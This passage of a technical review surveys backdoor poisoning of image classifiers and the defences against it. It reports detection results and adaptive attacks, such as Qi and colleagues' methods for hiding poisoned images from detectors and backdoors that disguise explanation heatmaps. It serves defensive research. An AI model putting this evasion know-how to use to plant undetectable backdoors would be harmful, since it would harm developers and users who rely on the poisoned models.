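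Spectral signatures and SPECTRE require an estimate of the amount of poison. If a defender expects at most 250 poisoned images in a class that actually contains 500 of them, either method removes 375 images and leaves at least 125 poisoned ones. That is more than the 75 or so that Turner and colleagues needed for their attack. SPECTRE also uses the estimate to calculate the clean covariance, so an error affects its scores too. Hayase and colleagues set the limit from the true number of poisoned images, so their tests avoid this difficulty. SCAn needs trusted images but no such estimate. Activation clustering needs neither if the defender can train further networks to test suspicious clusters.

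The detectors also need enough poisoned samples to form a direction or a cluster. None of the three methods in Hayase and colleagues' comparison could reliably find 15 poisoned images, although 15 were too few to create a working backdoor in their tests. SCAn can also check images one by one as users submit them to a finished model. Tang and colleagues estimate that it becomes reliable only after processing about 50 triggered images, so the first attacks would get through.

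How much clean data a method discards depends on how many classes it filters. The spectral signatures algorithm, as Tran and colleagues describe it, removes samples from every class. With a limit of 500 poisoned images per class, it discards 750 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes. If only one class is poisoned, with 500 images, at least 7,000 of the 7,500 discarded images are clean, or 14% of the original dataset. The retrained networks were as accurate as before, but a developer with less data might see accuracy fall.

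SPECTRE loses fewer clean images because it selects one class first. It chose the right class for every attack with a success rate above 33%. If it removes 750 images, including all 500 poisoned ones, it loses only 250 clean images. However, it always picks the class with the highest score, even when no class is poisoned, so a defender who applied it routinely would lose 750 clean images each time there was no attack.

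## Attacks designed to hide poisoned images among clean ones

Detectors that examine latent representations work only if the network represents poisoned images differently from clean ones. An attacker who knows this can try to remove the difference. This is easiest for someone who also controls the training, such as a firm hired to build the model. Tan and Shokri (2020) proposed such an attack in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*. Qi and colleagues describe attackers of this kind as making the similarity of poisoned and clean representations part of the training objective.

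A developer who collects data and trains their own model faces a weaker attacker, who controls only part of the data. Qi and colleagues asked whether poisoned and clean images must separate in that case. The cover images in Tang and colleagues' attack had brought the two groups closer together, but SCAn still found the poisoned images.

### Making the trigger insufficient on its own

Qi and colleagues arranged the poisoned data so that the network cannot rely on the trigger alone. In an ordinary attack, a rule such as "a yellow square means speed limit" fits every triggered training image, so the network can ignore the rest of the picture. If the rule doesn't fit them all, the network has to combine the trigger with ordinary features. Its representation of a poisoned image then contains both, and lies closer to those of clean images. The researchers also made the poisoned images less alike,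 so they would be less likely to cluster.

To hide poisoned images, an attack only has to narrow the gap between them and the clean images. With 150 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones, Tran and colleagues' guarantee for spectral signatures no longer holds once the gap falls below about 14σ.

The main tests used CIFAR-10 and two adaptive attacks, one with a faint blended image as its trigger and one with small patches. Qi and colleagues compared them with six earlier attacks. Each attack used 150 "payload" images, the poisoned images labelled as the target class, which make up 0.3% of the training set. The figures are averages over three runs:

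| Attack | Success without a defence | Removed by spectral signatures | Removed by activation clustering | Removed by SCAn | Removed by SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, as in *BadNets* | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Blended image | 89.0% | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Clean-label | 93.6% | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% | 1.6% |
| With cover images | 96.5% | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |
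| Different trigger for each image (Dynamic) | 97.5% | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% | 7.7% |
| Different trigger for each image (ISSBA) | 95.3% | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Adaptive, blended | 76.5% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive, patches | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE gives the clearest comparison because it removed nearly all the poison from every earlier attack. Clustering and SCAn also missed the ordinary blended attack completely, so the adaptation does not fully explain their zeros in the last two rows. After filtering by any of the three detectors other than SPECTRE, the two adaptive attacks still succeeded at least 62% and 93% of the time, respectively. Clean accuracy was about 91.5% with either attack, compared with 92.0% for a network trained on clean data.

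Spectral signatures discarded 225 images from each class and removed 10% to 13% of the adaptive poison. This is only a little better than discarding the same number at random, which would remove about 4%.

The test conditions favoured the detectors. Qi and colleagues gave spectral signatures and SPECTRE the number of payload images. They also trained networks with and without data augmentation, which randomly crops or flips the training images, and reported whichever result was better for the defender. The adaptive attacks altered some images beyond the 150, so the researchers checked whether this explained the difference by repeating the comparison with 300 poisoned images in each earlier attack. SPECTRE still removed at least 98.7% of them.

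### What hiding costs the attacker

Hiding reduced the success of the blended attack from 89.0% to 76.5%. When Qi and colleagues strengthened the hiding further, success fell as low as 56.5% without any defence. Weakening it restored success to 89.0%, but SPECTRE then removed 67.3% of the poison and cut success to 9.1%. Hiding did not reduce the success of the patch attack on CIFAR-10. On the German road signs of GTSRB, however, the hidden patch attack succeeded only 63.1% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary patch.

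An attacker cannot get the same protection just by using less poison. When the ordinary blended attack used only 50 poisoned images, SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of them, and the attack succeeded 8.7% of the time after retraining. Raising the number of payload images to 1,000 made both adaptive attacks considerably easier to detect, because the network learned a strong signal for the trigger despite the attacker's precautions.

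Some difference between poisoned and clean images remained even at 150. Qi and colleagues trained a support vector machine to separate the two groups, using labels that showed which images were poisoned. The groups were much closer together than in ordinary attacks but did not overlap completely. A real defender doesn't have those labels, but a better detector might find the same difference without them. Qi and colleagues do not settle whether an attacker who controls only data could eliminate it.

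Results also varied with the network and the data. On another architecture, VGG-16, spectral signatures removed 59.3% of the blended attack's poison and 53.3% of the patch attack's. On the road signs, the method removed 43.0% and 74.4% respectively, but also discarded 18% and 25% of the clean images. SPECTRE found no adaptive poison in the road signs, but it also missed three of the four ordinary attacks, so this failure is only weak evidence that the adaptation hid the poison.

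Although the attacks evaded these four detectors, another defence still worked against one of them. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a small trigger for each class and then trains the model to ignore it. It reduced the patch attack's success rate to 2.2%, but left the blended attack's at 72.4%.

### When a trigger is also a natural feature

Qi and colleagues showed that one assumption about poisoned data can fail. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that every detector needs some such assumption. Robust statistics can identify bad samples because it starts from a description of the good ones, such as that they follow a normal distribution. No comparable description exists for photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without one, a detector cannot distinguish a trigger from a natural feature of the data.

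Researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on these images was more likely to label other pictures as cats if they contained a hat. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a picture can make a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to label it "deer".

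Suppose two identical data sets each contain 150 photographs of cats in hats. The cats' owners took the photographs in the first set, while an attacker supplied those in the second to make hats a trigger. An outlier filter that examines only the data must treat both sets alike. If it removes 80% of the photographs, it has a true positive rate of 80% on the poisoned set but also discards 80% of the harmless photographs in the other. Training a network on the data and examining its activations doesn't help, because identical data lead to the same kinds of network.

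To do better, a defender needs either other information, such as a record of who supplied each image, or an assumption about what attackers do.

By this argument, no filter can work against every possible trigger, but a filter can still work against many actual attacks. Anyone who knows road signs can see that a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is mislabelled, however it got into the dataset. The hats were only somewhat realistic, and a person checking the images might have noticed many of them. Khaddaj and colleagues suggest that better editing or an image generator could make them more convincing.

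A model that takes hats as evidence of cats is easy to manipulate whether or not an attacker added the hats, so a defender might want to remove the photographs in both cases. But a filter that removed every rare feature would make the model much less accurate because, as Khaddaj and colleagues note, many of the features it needs occur in only a few training images.

Other defences also rely on assumptions that attackers can violate. Some are designed for small triggers, but an attacker can use a larger one, such as a hat. Others rely on poisoned samples not improving accuracy on clean data, but a clean-label poisoned sample is correctly labelled and may well improve it. Ensembles with guaranteed predictions depend on features that many samples share, and lose accuracy when rarer features matter.

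### Searching for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues' own detector assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data set. A feature is anything that an image either has or lacks, such as a hat or a yellow square. Let g(k) be a model's average output on images with the feature when its training set contains k other images with that feature. The output here is the margin by which the model prefers the image's given label to the alternatives. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more such image:

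s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A successful backdoor must be strong for some number of poisoned images. Without poisoned images, the model rarely gives triggered images the target label, so g(0) is low. After a successful attack, g is high. If g rises from −5 to 10 over 150 poisoned images, the average strength is 15/150 = 0.1, so the strength must be at least 0.1 at some point in that range.

To find the trigger without knowing what it is, the detector works as follows:

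1. Train many models on random subsets of the data.
2. For each training image z, fit a formula that predicts the models' output on z from the images in their training subsets: output on z ≈ Σ w(z, i), where the sum runs over the images i in the subset.
3. Search for groups of images that most increase the outputs on one another, after correcting for images that affect outputs everywhere.
4. Score each image by how often it appears in such groups, remove the images with the highest scores and retrain.

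The weight w(z, i) estimates how much training on image i raises the output on z. Suppose three poisoned images each raise the output on the other two by 0.5. Their six weights add up to 3. If an unrelated clean image replaces one of them, only two weights of 0.5 remain, and the total falls to 1. The exact search is too slow for a data set of this size, so the detector starts from random groups and swaps images in and out as long as this raises the total.

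This approach uses the other poisoned images in the training set to measure the behaviour that the attacker planted, whereas RONI depends on validation images that lack the trigger. It also considers samples in groups, so it can detect harm that they cause only in combination.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested it on eight versions of the attacks by Gu and colleagues and Turner and colleagues, using CIFAR-10 and poison rates from 1.5% to 10%. They removed a tenth of the training images, or a fifth in one case. The table shows accuracy on test images with the trigger, counted by their true labels, so a high figure means that the defence worked. It includes three of the eight versions:

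| Attack | Poison rate | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 1.5% | 19.9% | 31.0% | 20.2% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Clean-label | 5% | 41.9% | 85.6% | 51.2% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Clean-label, trigger only | 10% | 52.1% | 71.9% | 52.3% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The new detector restored accuracy on triggered images to between 83% and 85% in all eight versions, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Inverse self-paced learning, an earlier defence that assumes poisoned samples do not improve clean accuracy, did slightly better on six of the eight. The new detector did better on the two simple clean-label attacks, which add the trigger to images of the target class and change nothing else. SPECTRE did badly here when the poisoned images had wrong labels, but it removed all the poison from a similar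 attack in Qi and colleagues' tests, so its performance must depend on the network, the trigger or the implementation.

The detector requires too much computation for most purposes. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models for each version of the attack, which would take more than eleven days even at ten seconds per model. The detector also discards a fixed share of the data. When it removes a tenth of a 50,000-image set with 1.5% poison, at least 4,250 of the 5,000 discarded images are clean.

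None of these eight attacks took the detector into account, but one exposed a weakness that an adaptive attacker could use. The detector measures strength at a single point, set by the share of the data each model trains on. With 5% poison, a random half of the data contains about 1,250 poisoned images, which was enough for the model to learn the trigger fully. Adding another poisoned image then made no difference, so the trigger's strength was close to zero. Strength ranked a random poisoned image above a random clean one 61% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Training on 30% of the data instead raised this to 99%. A defender who does not know the poison rate would have to try several training-set sizes and train many more models for each.

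An attacker could also choose a trigger weaker than some natural feature. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that the natural feature would then be a more effective trigger, so there would be no reason for a defence to target the planted one instead. This fits their view of triggers as features, but the planted trigger would still work.

### Following a sample through the network

Three defences from 2025 and 2026 were tested against adaptive attackers by the teams that proposed them. Each team chose the attacks itself, and only one used both of Qi and colleagues' attacks unchanged.

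*TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) checks individual inputs to a trained network, so it can stop a triggered image at the moment of use but does not produce a clean training set. At each layer, it measures how close the input lies to examples of the class that the network finally predicts. A real speed-limit sign should stay near other speed-limit signs at every layer. A stop sign with a yellow square as the trigger starts near the stop signs and moves towards the speed-limit signs as it passes through the layers.

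An earlier version of the method weighted every layer equally, and Qi and colleagues' attacks evaded it. The new version makes more use of the class labels and gives more weight to the layers that best separate poisoned inputs from clean ones. Mo and colleagues also designed a harder attack, in which the same trigger leads to different target classes depending on other features of the image.

They report a precision above 90% and an F1 score above 85% against all these attacks. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are malicious, and the F1 score combines it with the true positive rate:

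F1 = 2 · precision · true positive rate / (precision + true positive rate)

Even with perfect precision, an F1 score of 85% corresponds to a true positive rate of only 74%, so about a quarter of the malicious inputs pass at the reported limits. High precision on a test set with many malicious samples would also not carry over to training data in which poison is rare.

### Separating data with the help of an outside model

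Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, do sort the training data. They get outside information from CLIP, a public model that has learned from captioned images and can classify new pictures without further training. For each training image x with label y, they compute

−log p(y | x)

once with CLIP's probability and once with that of a model briefly trained on the suspect data. If CLIP gives a stop sign a probability of 0.01 for its label "speed limit", the score is 4.6. A correctly labelled sign with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.1. A high score from CLIP therefore suggests a wrong label. A very low score from the suspect model may reveal a clean-label attack, because the trigger makes those images easy to learn.

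The method treats an image as suspicious if CLIP's score for it is in the top tenth or the backdoored model's score for it is in the bottom tenth. It then trains the backdoored model further to learn from the apparently clean images, unlearn the labels of the suspicious ones and match CLIP's outputs on them. In the main tests on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average success rate of 11 attacks from 97.2% to 0.2%.

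Sorting the data is only part of the defence. When Xu and colleagues left out the other two steps and just trained the backdoored model further on the apparently clean images, attacks still succeeded 86.3% of the time on average. Because they kept training the same model, this doesn't show how well the sorted data would work for training a new one.

The outside model also has to perform well on the task. On a set of photographed house numbers, CLIP was right only 13.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and one attack still succeeded 100% of the time. CLIP might itself contain a backdoor, since the version Xu and colleagues used was trained on a large web collection. They tested this possibility with a simple patch, and the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time, but the suspect model's score can detect such a patch without CLIP's help.

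### Trapping the backdoor in a decoy

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, change the training rather than filter the data. They add a small branch that runs from the input to the classifier alongside the main network. A trigger is easier to learn than the shape of a bird or a truck, so the small branch learns it first. Extra loss terms then push this branch and the main network to give different answers, which keeps the main network from learning the trigger later. After training, the developer removes the backdoor by deleting the small branch.

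Both Xu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues designed attacks against their own defences:

| Defence | What the adaptive attack tries to do | Success without the defence | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-guided separation | Make a clean-label trigger harder to learn (three versions) | 91.1% to 100% | 1.0% to 2.4% |
| CLIP-guided separation | Confuse CLIP by mixing two classes in one picture (two versions) | 77.7% and 85.0% | 1.2% and 0.3% |
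| Decoy branch | Slow down the learning of poisoned images | 99.99% | 0% |
| Decoy branch | Keep the small branch from learning the trigger | 99.84% | 0.01% |
| Decoy branch | Make poisoned images resemble clean ones to the network | 80.84% | 1.90% |

Little survived in any row, but the attacks could have been harder to defend against. The first attack on CLIP-guided separation uses the weaker, varied triggers from Qi and colleagues' design but not the arrangement that stops the network relying on the trigger alone. It also poisons 5% of the training images, which is 2,500 on a set the size of CIFAR-10. Qi and colleagues' attacks had already become much easier to detect at 1,000 poisoned images.

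Even so, many of the poisoned images escaped the sorting step. Xu and colleagues found that these had only a weak trigger, while the method caught most of the images with a strong one. The mixed pictures failed because the attacker's label matched neither of the two classes in the picture. CLIP's predictions were split between those two classes, so the label still looked wrong. Anyone can run CLIP, so a more careful attacker could check in advance which poisoned images would pass, but the experiments did not include such an attack.

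In the tests of the decoy branch, the attacker optimised the triggers on their own network. The victim then trained a new network from a different random starting point, and the triggers no longer had the intended effect. Zhu and colleagues say the attacks failed because the triggers transferred poorly. The results therefore show that these triggers were fragile, but are weaker evidence about attacks that don't depend on a specific network. Qi and colleagues' attacks don't depend on one, but they were not among the ten in the main tests.

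Two of those ten attacks come close, because they also include triggered images with correct labels. The decoy branch reduced their success rates from 92% and 85% to about 1%. But when Zhu and colleagues made the branch one block smaller or larger, or removed the part that helps it focus on small regions, both attacks succeeded between 65% and 88% of the time. The success rates of attacks using simple patches or blended images stayed near 0% with every version. Zhu and colleagues recommend matching the branch to the size of the main network and adjusting it when a new attack appears, but a defender who doesn't know about the attack cannot tell that the branch needs adjusting.

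## Outlier detection on explanation heatmaps

A network's activations include a lot of information that hardly affects its answer. Interpretability methods try to isolate what matters by estimating how much each part of an image contributed to the answer. If a network classifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign because of a yellow square, the explanation for that image should differ from the explanation for a real speed-limit sign. A defender can therefore look for outliers among the explanations instead of the activations.

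### From a score back to the pixels

A heatmap gives each pixel a number for its contribution to the network's score for one class. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) calculates these numbers by starting from the score and passing it back through the network. Each unit j divides its relevance R_j among the units below it, in proportion to what they contributed:

R_i = Σ_j [a_i·w_ij / Σ_k a_k·w_kj] · R_j

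Here a_i is the activation of unit i and w_ij is the weight of its connection to unit j. The total stays the same at every layer. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) compares this to the conservation of current in an electrical circuit.

Take a network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output, the score for "speed limit". A stop sign with a yellow square has the inputs border = 1, lettering = 2 and square = 1. The rest of the calculation is:

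- hidden unit 1 = 1·border + 0.5·lettering = 2
- hidden unit 2 = 0.5·lettering + 3·square = 4
- score = 0.5·2 + 2·4 = 9

Of the score of 9, hidden unit 1 contributed 1 and hidden unit 2 contributed 8. Each unit then divides its relevance among the inputs. Three quarters of hidden unit 2's activation came from the square, so the square receives three quarters of 8:

| Input | Relevance through unit 1 | Relevance through unit 2 | Total |
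|---|---|---|---|
| Border | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lettering | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Square | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| All inputs | 1 | 8 | 9 |

The square accounts for two thirds of the score, and without it the score would fall to 3. Real networks also have negative weights, so some pixels count against the class. Several variants of the rule give positive contributions more weight.

### Heatmap Clustering

Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022), in *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, applied k-means to heatmaps instead of activations. They used images of German road signs from GTSRB, scaled to 32 × 32 pixels, and a small network with about a million parameters. The attacks aimed to make the network classify speed-limit signs for 50 as signs for 80, with a yellow-green sticker of 3 × 3 pixels as the trigger. In the ordinary attack, they placed the sticker at random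 positions near the centre of "50" signs and labelled these signs "80". In the clean-label attack, they distorted real "80" signs using the approach of Turner and colleagues, then added the sticker.

The method examines one class at a time:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Use LRP to compute a heatmap for every training image in the class, starting from the score for that class.
3. Keep only the pixels that make up the top 99% of each heatmap's relevance.
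4. Divide the heatmaps into two clusters with k-means, using the Gromov-Wasserstein distance.

With an ordinary distance, two heatmaps would differ if the sticker were in different places. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance instead compares how far apart the relevant pixels are within each heatmap, weighted by their relevance. No two pixels of a 3 × 3 sticker are more than about 2.8 pixels apart, wherever the sticker is, while the relevant pixels of a real "80" may spread across the whole sign. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance between two heatmaps that highlight only the sticker is therefore small, even if one sticker is higher up.

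Some of the results are below. The percentages of poison refer to the target class, not the whole training set:

| Attack | Poison in the class | Activation clustering: true / false positive rate | Heatmap Clustering: true / false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 33% | 90.8% / 3.3% | 99.9% / 0% |
| Wrong labels | 10% | 96.2% / 13.8% | 92.9% / 0% |
| Wrong labels | 5% | 20.7% / 40.1% | 90.8% / 0.1% |
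| Wrong labels | 2% | 0% / 46.0% | 0% / 46.1% |
| Clean-label | 33% | 97.2% / 0% | 98.7% / 0% |
| Clean-label | 10% | 89.7% / 0% | 98.2% / 0% |
| Clean-label | 5% | 84.2% / 0.1% | 96.3% / 0% |
| Clean-label | 2% | 100% / 44.6% | 100% / 45.6% |

Heatmap Clustering's main advantage is that it removes far fewer clean images. This also holds for clean-label attacks, although the table doesn't show it. Schulth and colleagues repeated the clean-label attack ten times, poisoning a third of the class and varying the images and the sticker's position. Activation clustering removed 12.8% of the clean images on average, while Heatmap Clustering removed none. However, they reduced the activations with principal component analysis, which probably put activation clustering at a disadvantage, as in Hayase and colleagues' comparison.

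They did not test spectral signatures on the same data. They tried heatmaps because Anders and colleagues had found that spectral signatures detected ordinary backdoors well but did little better than guessing on "Clever Hans" artefacts. These are accidental shortcuts in the data, such as a watermark that occurs only on photographs of one class. A clean-label trigger resembles such an artefact because it occurs only on correctly labelled images of one class. But tests by Hayase and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues gave mixed results for spectral signatures on clean-label attacks.

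### Which cluster is poisoned

Schulth and colleagues assume that the defender knows which class is suspicious, and they give no rule for deciding which of that class's two clusters is poisoned. All their figures are consistent with calling the smaller cluster poisoned.

This explains the odd results at 2%, where both methods found none of the mislabelled poison but all of the clean-label poison. In each case, k-means split the clean images almost evenly and put all the poisoned images on one side. The true positive rate is 100% if that side is the smaller one and 0% if it is the larger. Both results are failures, because deleting the smaller cluster would remove nearly half of the clean images. The ordinary attack still succeeded every time at 2%, which is about 34 poisoned images, judging by the percentages reported for the 5% run.

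Heatmap Clustering builds on spectral relevance analysis. According to *This looks more like that* (2021), this method shrinks the LRP heatmaps of a data set and searches them for clusters, which an analyst then has to interpret. The analyst could compare a few heatmaps from each cluster and would probably notice if one group highlighted a small square. Anders and colleagues consider interpreting the clusters a lot of work for data sets with many classes.

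Heatmap Clustering is also much slower than activation clustering, because the time to compare two heatmaps grows with the square of the number of relevant pixels. Schulth and colleagues suggest running activation clustering first and using heatmaps only if the two clusters differ enough in size. In their 5% test with wrong labels, this check would probably have missed the attack, because activation clustering split the class about 39 to 61, and even clean classes can split less evenly than that.

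### NeuronInspect

*NeuronInspect* (2019), by Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, describes a method that could supply the suspicious class. The method is meant for someone who has received a trained model and has only clean images to test it with. It detects whether the model has a backdoor and identifies the target class, but it doesn't identify poisoned training samples.

NeuronInspect uses the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. LRP would help little here, because it gives no relevance to a trigger that isn't in the image. In the small network above, the input for the yellow square is 0 when a stop sign doesn't have the square, so LRP gives that input a relevance of 0. But raising the input slightly would increase the "speed limit" score by 2·3 = 6 times the change. The gradient can therefore reveal the location of a trigger on an image that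 doesn't contain it.

For each output class, the method computes such heatmaps for several clean images, ignoring negative gradients. It then measures three features:

- sparseness, the sum of all the values in the heatmap, which is low if only a few pixels matter
- smoothness, which is low if the values change gradually from pixel to pixel
- persistence, which is low if the same pixels stand out whatever the image shows

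A weighted sum f combines the three features. The target class should have an unusually low f, because the trigger is compact and works on any image. The anomaly index measures how unusual a class is:

anomaly index = |f − median of f| / MAD

where MAD is the median distance of the classes from their median. If the median is 50 and the MAD is 5, a class with f = 30 has an index of 4. NeuronInspect flags classes on the low side with an index above 2.

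On GTSRB, with 1% of the training data poisoned, the target class had an index between 3.04 and 4.03 for square triggers from 6 × 6 to 14 × 14 pixels. The highest index for a clean model was 1.34. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, missed the largest squares and took about ten times as long. On handwritten digits, a trigger of a single bright pixel gave an index of 3.64, compared with 1.77 for a clean model. That clean index is not far below the threshold of 2, and the false alarm rate at that threshold is unknown because the paper reports only one clean model for each data set.

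A defender could use NeuronInspect to find the target class and Heatmap Clustering to search it for poisoned images. Neither paper tests this combination.

### Whether the trigger dominates the explanation

Both methods rely on the trigger standing out in the heatmap. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, tested this with seven explanation methods, not including LRP, on 36 backdoored ImageNet models. They replaced the area each method highlighted with the original pixels and checked whether the model then gave the correct answer. For a VGG-16 model with a 20 × 20 trigger in the corner, this restored the correct answer for 63% to 98% of the images, depending on the explanation method. With a 60 × 60 trigger, it did so for only 24% to 64%. One explanation method highlighted only the edges of large triggers, so much of the trigger remained.

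The results depended on the network as well as the trigger. With the same large trigger on another architecture, ResNet-50, the repair worked for 81% to 97% of the images. Unlike repair, clustering doesn't need heatmaps that highlight the whole trigger, as long as the heatmaps of poisoned images resemble one another and differ from those of clean images.

Heatmap Clustering was much less effective against fainter stickers. In a clean-label attack with a third of the class poisoned, its true positive rate fell from 99.1% to 74.1% when the sticker's strength was lowered from 128 to 64 brightness levels. Activation clustering still found 90.4% of the poisoned images, but it removed 7.1% of the clean ones, compared with 1.0% for Heatmap Clustering. The attack had a 78.0% success rate when the attacker used full-strength stickers at test time. The poisoned images that Heatmap Clustering missed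 equalled about 8.5% of the original class, but Schulth and colleagues did not retrain the network to see whether these were enough for a backdoor.

They did not test triggers that cover the whole image. Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava tested one such trigger, a translucent pattern blended in at 10%, and NeuronInspect flagged the target class with an index of only 2.24. Compactness also mattered less than they had assumed. In a separate test with a square trigger, sparseness alone gave an index of 1.73 and smoothness alone 1.36, both below the threshold. Persistence alone gave 2.9, but also flagged two classes that were not targets.

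### The smallest part of an image that keeps the answer

A trigger can cover the whole image even if the network uses only part of it. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, search for that part directly. For each image x, their method, Cognitive Distillation, finds a mask m with values between 0 and 1 that minimises

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ + α‖m‖₁ + β·TV(m), where x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·δ

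Here f is the network's output and δ is random noise that replaces whatever the mask hides. The first term keeps the output the same, the second makes the mask small, and the third, the total variation, makes it smooth. The method flags an image as poisoned if the sum of its mask values, ‖m‖₁, is unusually low. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, the target class or the poison rate.

The researchers examined 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, including a blended trigger, a clean-label attack and one that slightly warps the picture. Eight changed the whole image, but the masks for their poisoned images were still small and scattered. To check that the parts kept by the masks were enough for an attack to work, the researchers poisoned the training data with only those parts of each trigger, about 40% of the image. The attacks worked nearly as well as with the full triggers, and three worked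 slightly better.

The network therefore seems to learn the simplest clue in a trigger, even if the trigger is large. But a small mask doesn't prove an attacker was involved. Huang, Ma and colleagues suggest the method could also find biases in face datasets, which implies that it would flag natural shortcuts. A filter would then remove harmless images as well, which is the problem Khaddaj and colleagues describe.

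They also tried three kinds of adaptive attack and found that an attacker could evade detection only partly, and only by giving up some of the attack's success or stealth.

### Attackers who also shape the explanation

An attacker who trains the model can control its explanations as well as its answers. *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* (Fang and Choromanska, 2020) describes a backdoor that changes the heatmap whenever a trigger appears. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) describes one that changes the classification but keeps the heatmap that the original model would have given without the trigger. The backdoored model classified a triggered picture of a dog as a car, but the heatmap still highlighted the dog's head.

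Noppel and colleagues tested a disguised backdoor against SentiNet, a defence that cuts out the highlighted part of an input and pastes it onto clean images to see whether it changes their classification too. A classifier using SentiNet's measurements could separate triggered from clean inputs with at least 97% accuracy for an ordinary backdoor, but at most 66.4% for the disguised one (guessing would give 50%). The disguise usually did not carry over from one explanation method to another, so a defender could compare several methods. An attacker might respond by training against all of them at once, which the researchers left to future work.

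This is a serious problem for NeuronInspect, because a buyer inspecting a finished model often has no control over its training. It matters less for Heatmap Clustering, where the defender trains the network and computes the heatmaps, so an attacker who controls only the data can't add a term to the training loss to manipulate the explanation. The attacker might still influence explanations through the data. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) points to research that poisoned only the training data to change partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output varies with one feature.

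The adaptive attacks by Qi and colleagues may be a more practical threat because the attacker needs to control only the data. A network trained on the poisoned data relies on ordinary features as well as the trigger, so its heatmaps would probably highlight both. Neither Heatmap Clustering nor NeuronInspect seems to have a published test against these attacks.

### Interpretability research in 2025 and 2026

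Recent interpretability research on image backdoors mostly relies on information that a developer screening new data doesn't have. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) finds directions in a network's activations that correspond to the backdoor and uses them to remove it, but the method requires knowing the trigger.

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes how to trace a triggered image back to the training images responsible for its classification. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned (50 images per class), the method found the responsible images almost perfectly, while older methods that estimate each sample's influence on the model performed poorly. Like tRONI, the method helps only after the defender has caught a triggered input.

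*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) covers seven image attacks, including blended and warping triggers. Its method needs trusted data that the model hasn't trained on. The paper also reports errors in BackdoorBench, a public leaderboard for backdoor research. For three attacks, the leaderboard lists identical results at poison rates of 0.1% and 1%, so comparisons based on those entries are unreliable.

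*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on detecting backdoored models, describes explanation heatmaps with abnormal patterns around triggers. It says that looking for these patterns may not work for object detection or image segmentation, because triggers usually don't produce clear anomalies in those tasks.

Simpler outlier detection, without computing explanations, may be more practical for screening training data. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) applies it to models that learn to match pictures with captions. The method looks for samples with unusual surroundings in the network's latent representations. It filtered 2.3 million captioned images from the web in under 15 minutes on four GPUs, and it detected the tested attacks nearly perfectly.

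## Bagging and the guarantee from majority voting

Bagging (short for bootstrap aggregating) trains many base classifiers, each on a random subsample of the data, and takes a majority vote among them. Unlike a filter, it leaves the poisoned samples in the data. If poison is rare and the subsamples are small, most subsamples contain none, and the classifiers trained on them vote as they would have without the attack. For example, if an attacker has poisoned 100 of 60,000 samples, a random subsample of 100 contains no poison about 85% of the time.

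### The first proposal

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011), in *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks*, proposed bagging as a defence against poisoning. They regarded poisoned samples as a kind of outlier, and earlier work had shown that bagging reduces the influence of outliers, especially if it draws the most unusual samples less often. They tested bagging on a widely used spam filter and a web intrusion detection system and called their preliminary results very promising, but they did not derive a guarantee.

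Their form of bagging could hardly have provided a guarantee. They trained each classifier on a bootstrap replicate, which normally has as many samples as the original set, drawn at random with replacement. Any given sample has about a 63% chance of appearing in a replicate. With only ten poisoned samples in the data, about one replicate in 22,000 would contain none of them, so almost every base classifier would train on some poison. A useful guarantee requires much smaller subsamples.

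### From vote shares to a certificate

In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) derived a certified poisoning size for majority voting, which is the largest number of poisoned samples that provably cannot change the ensemble's prediction for a given input.

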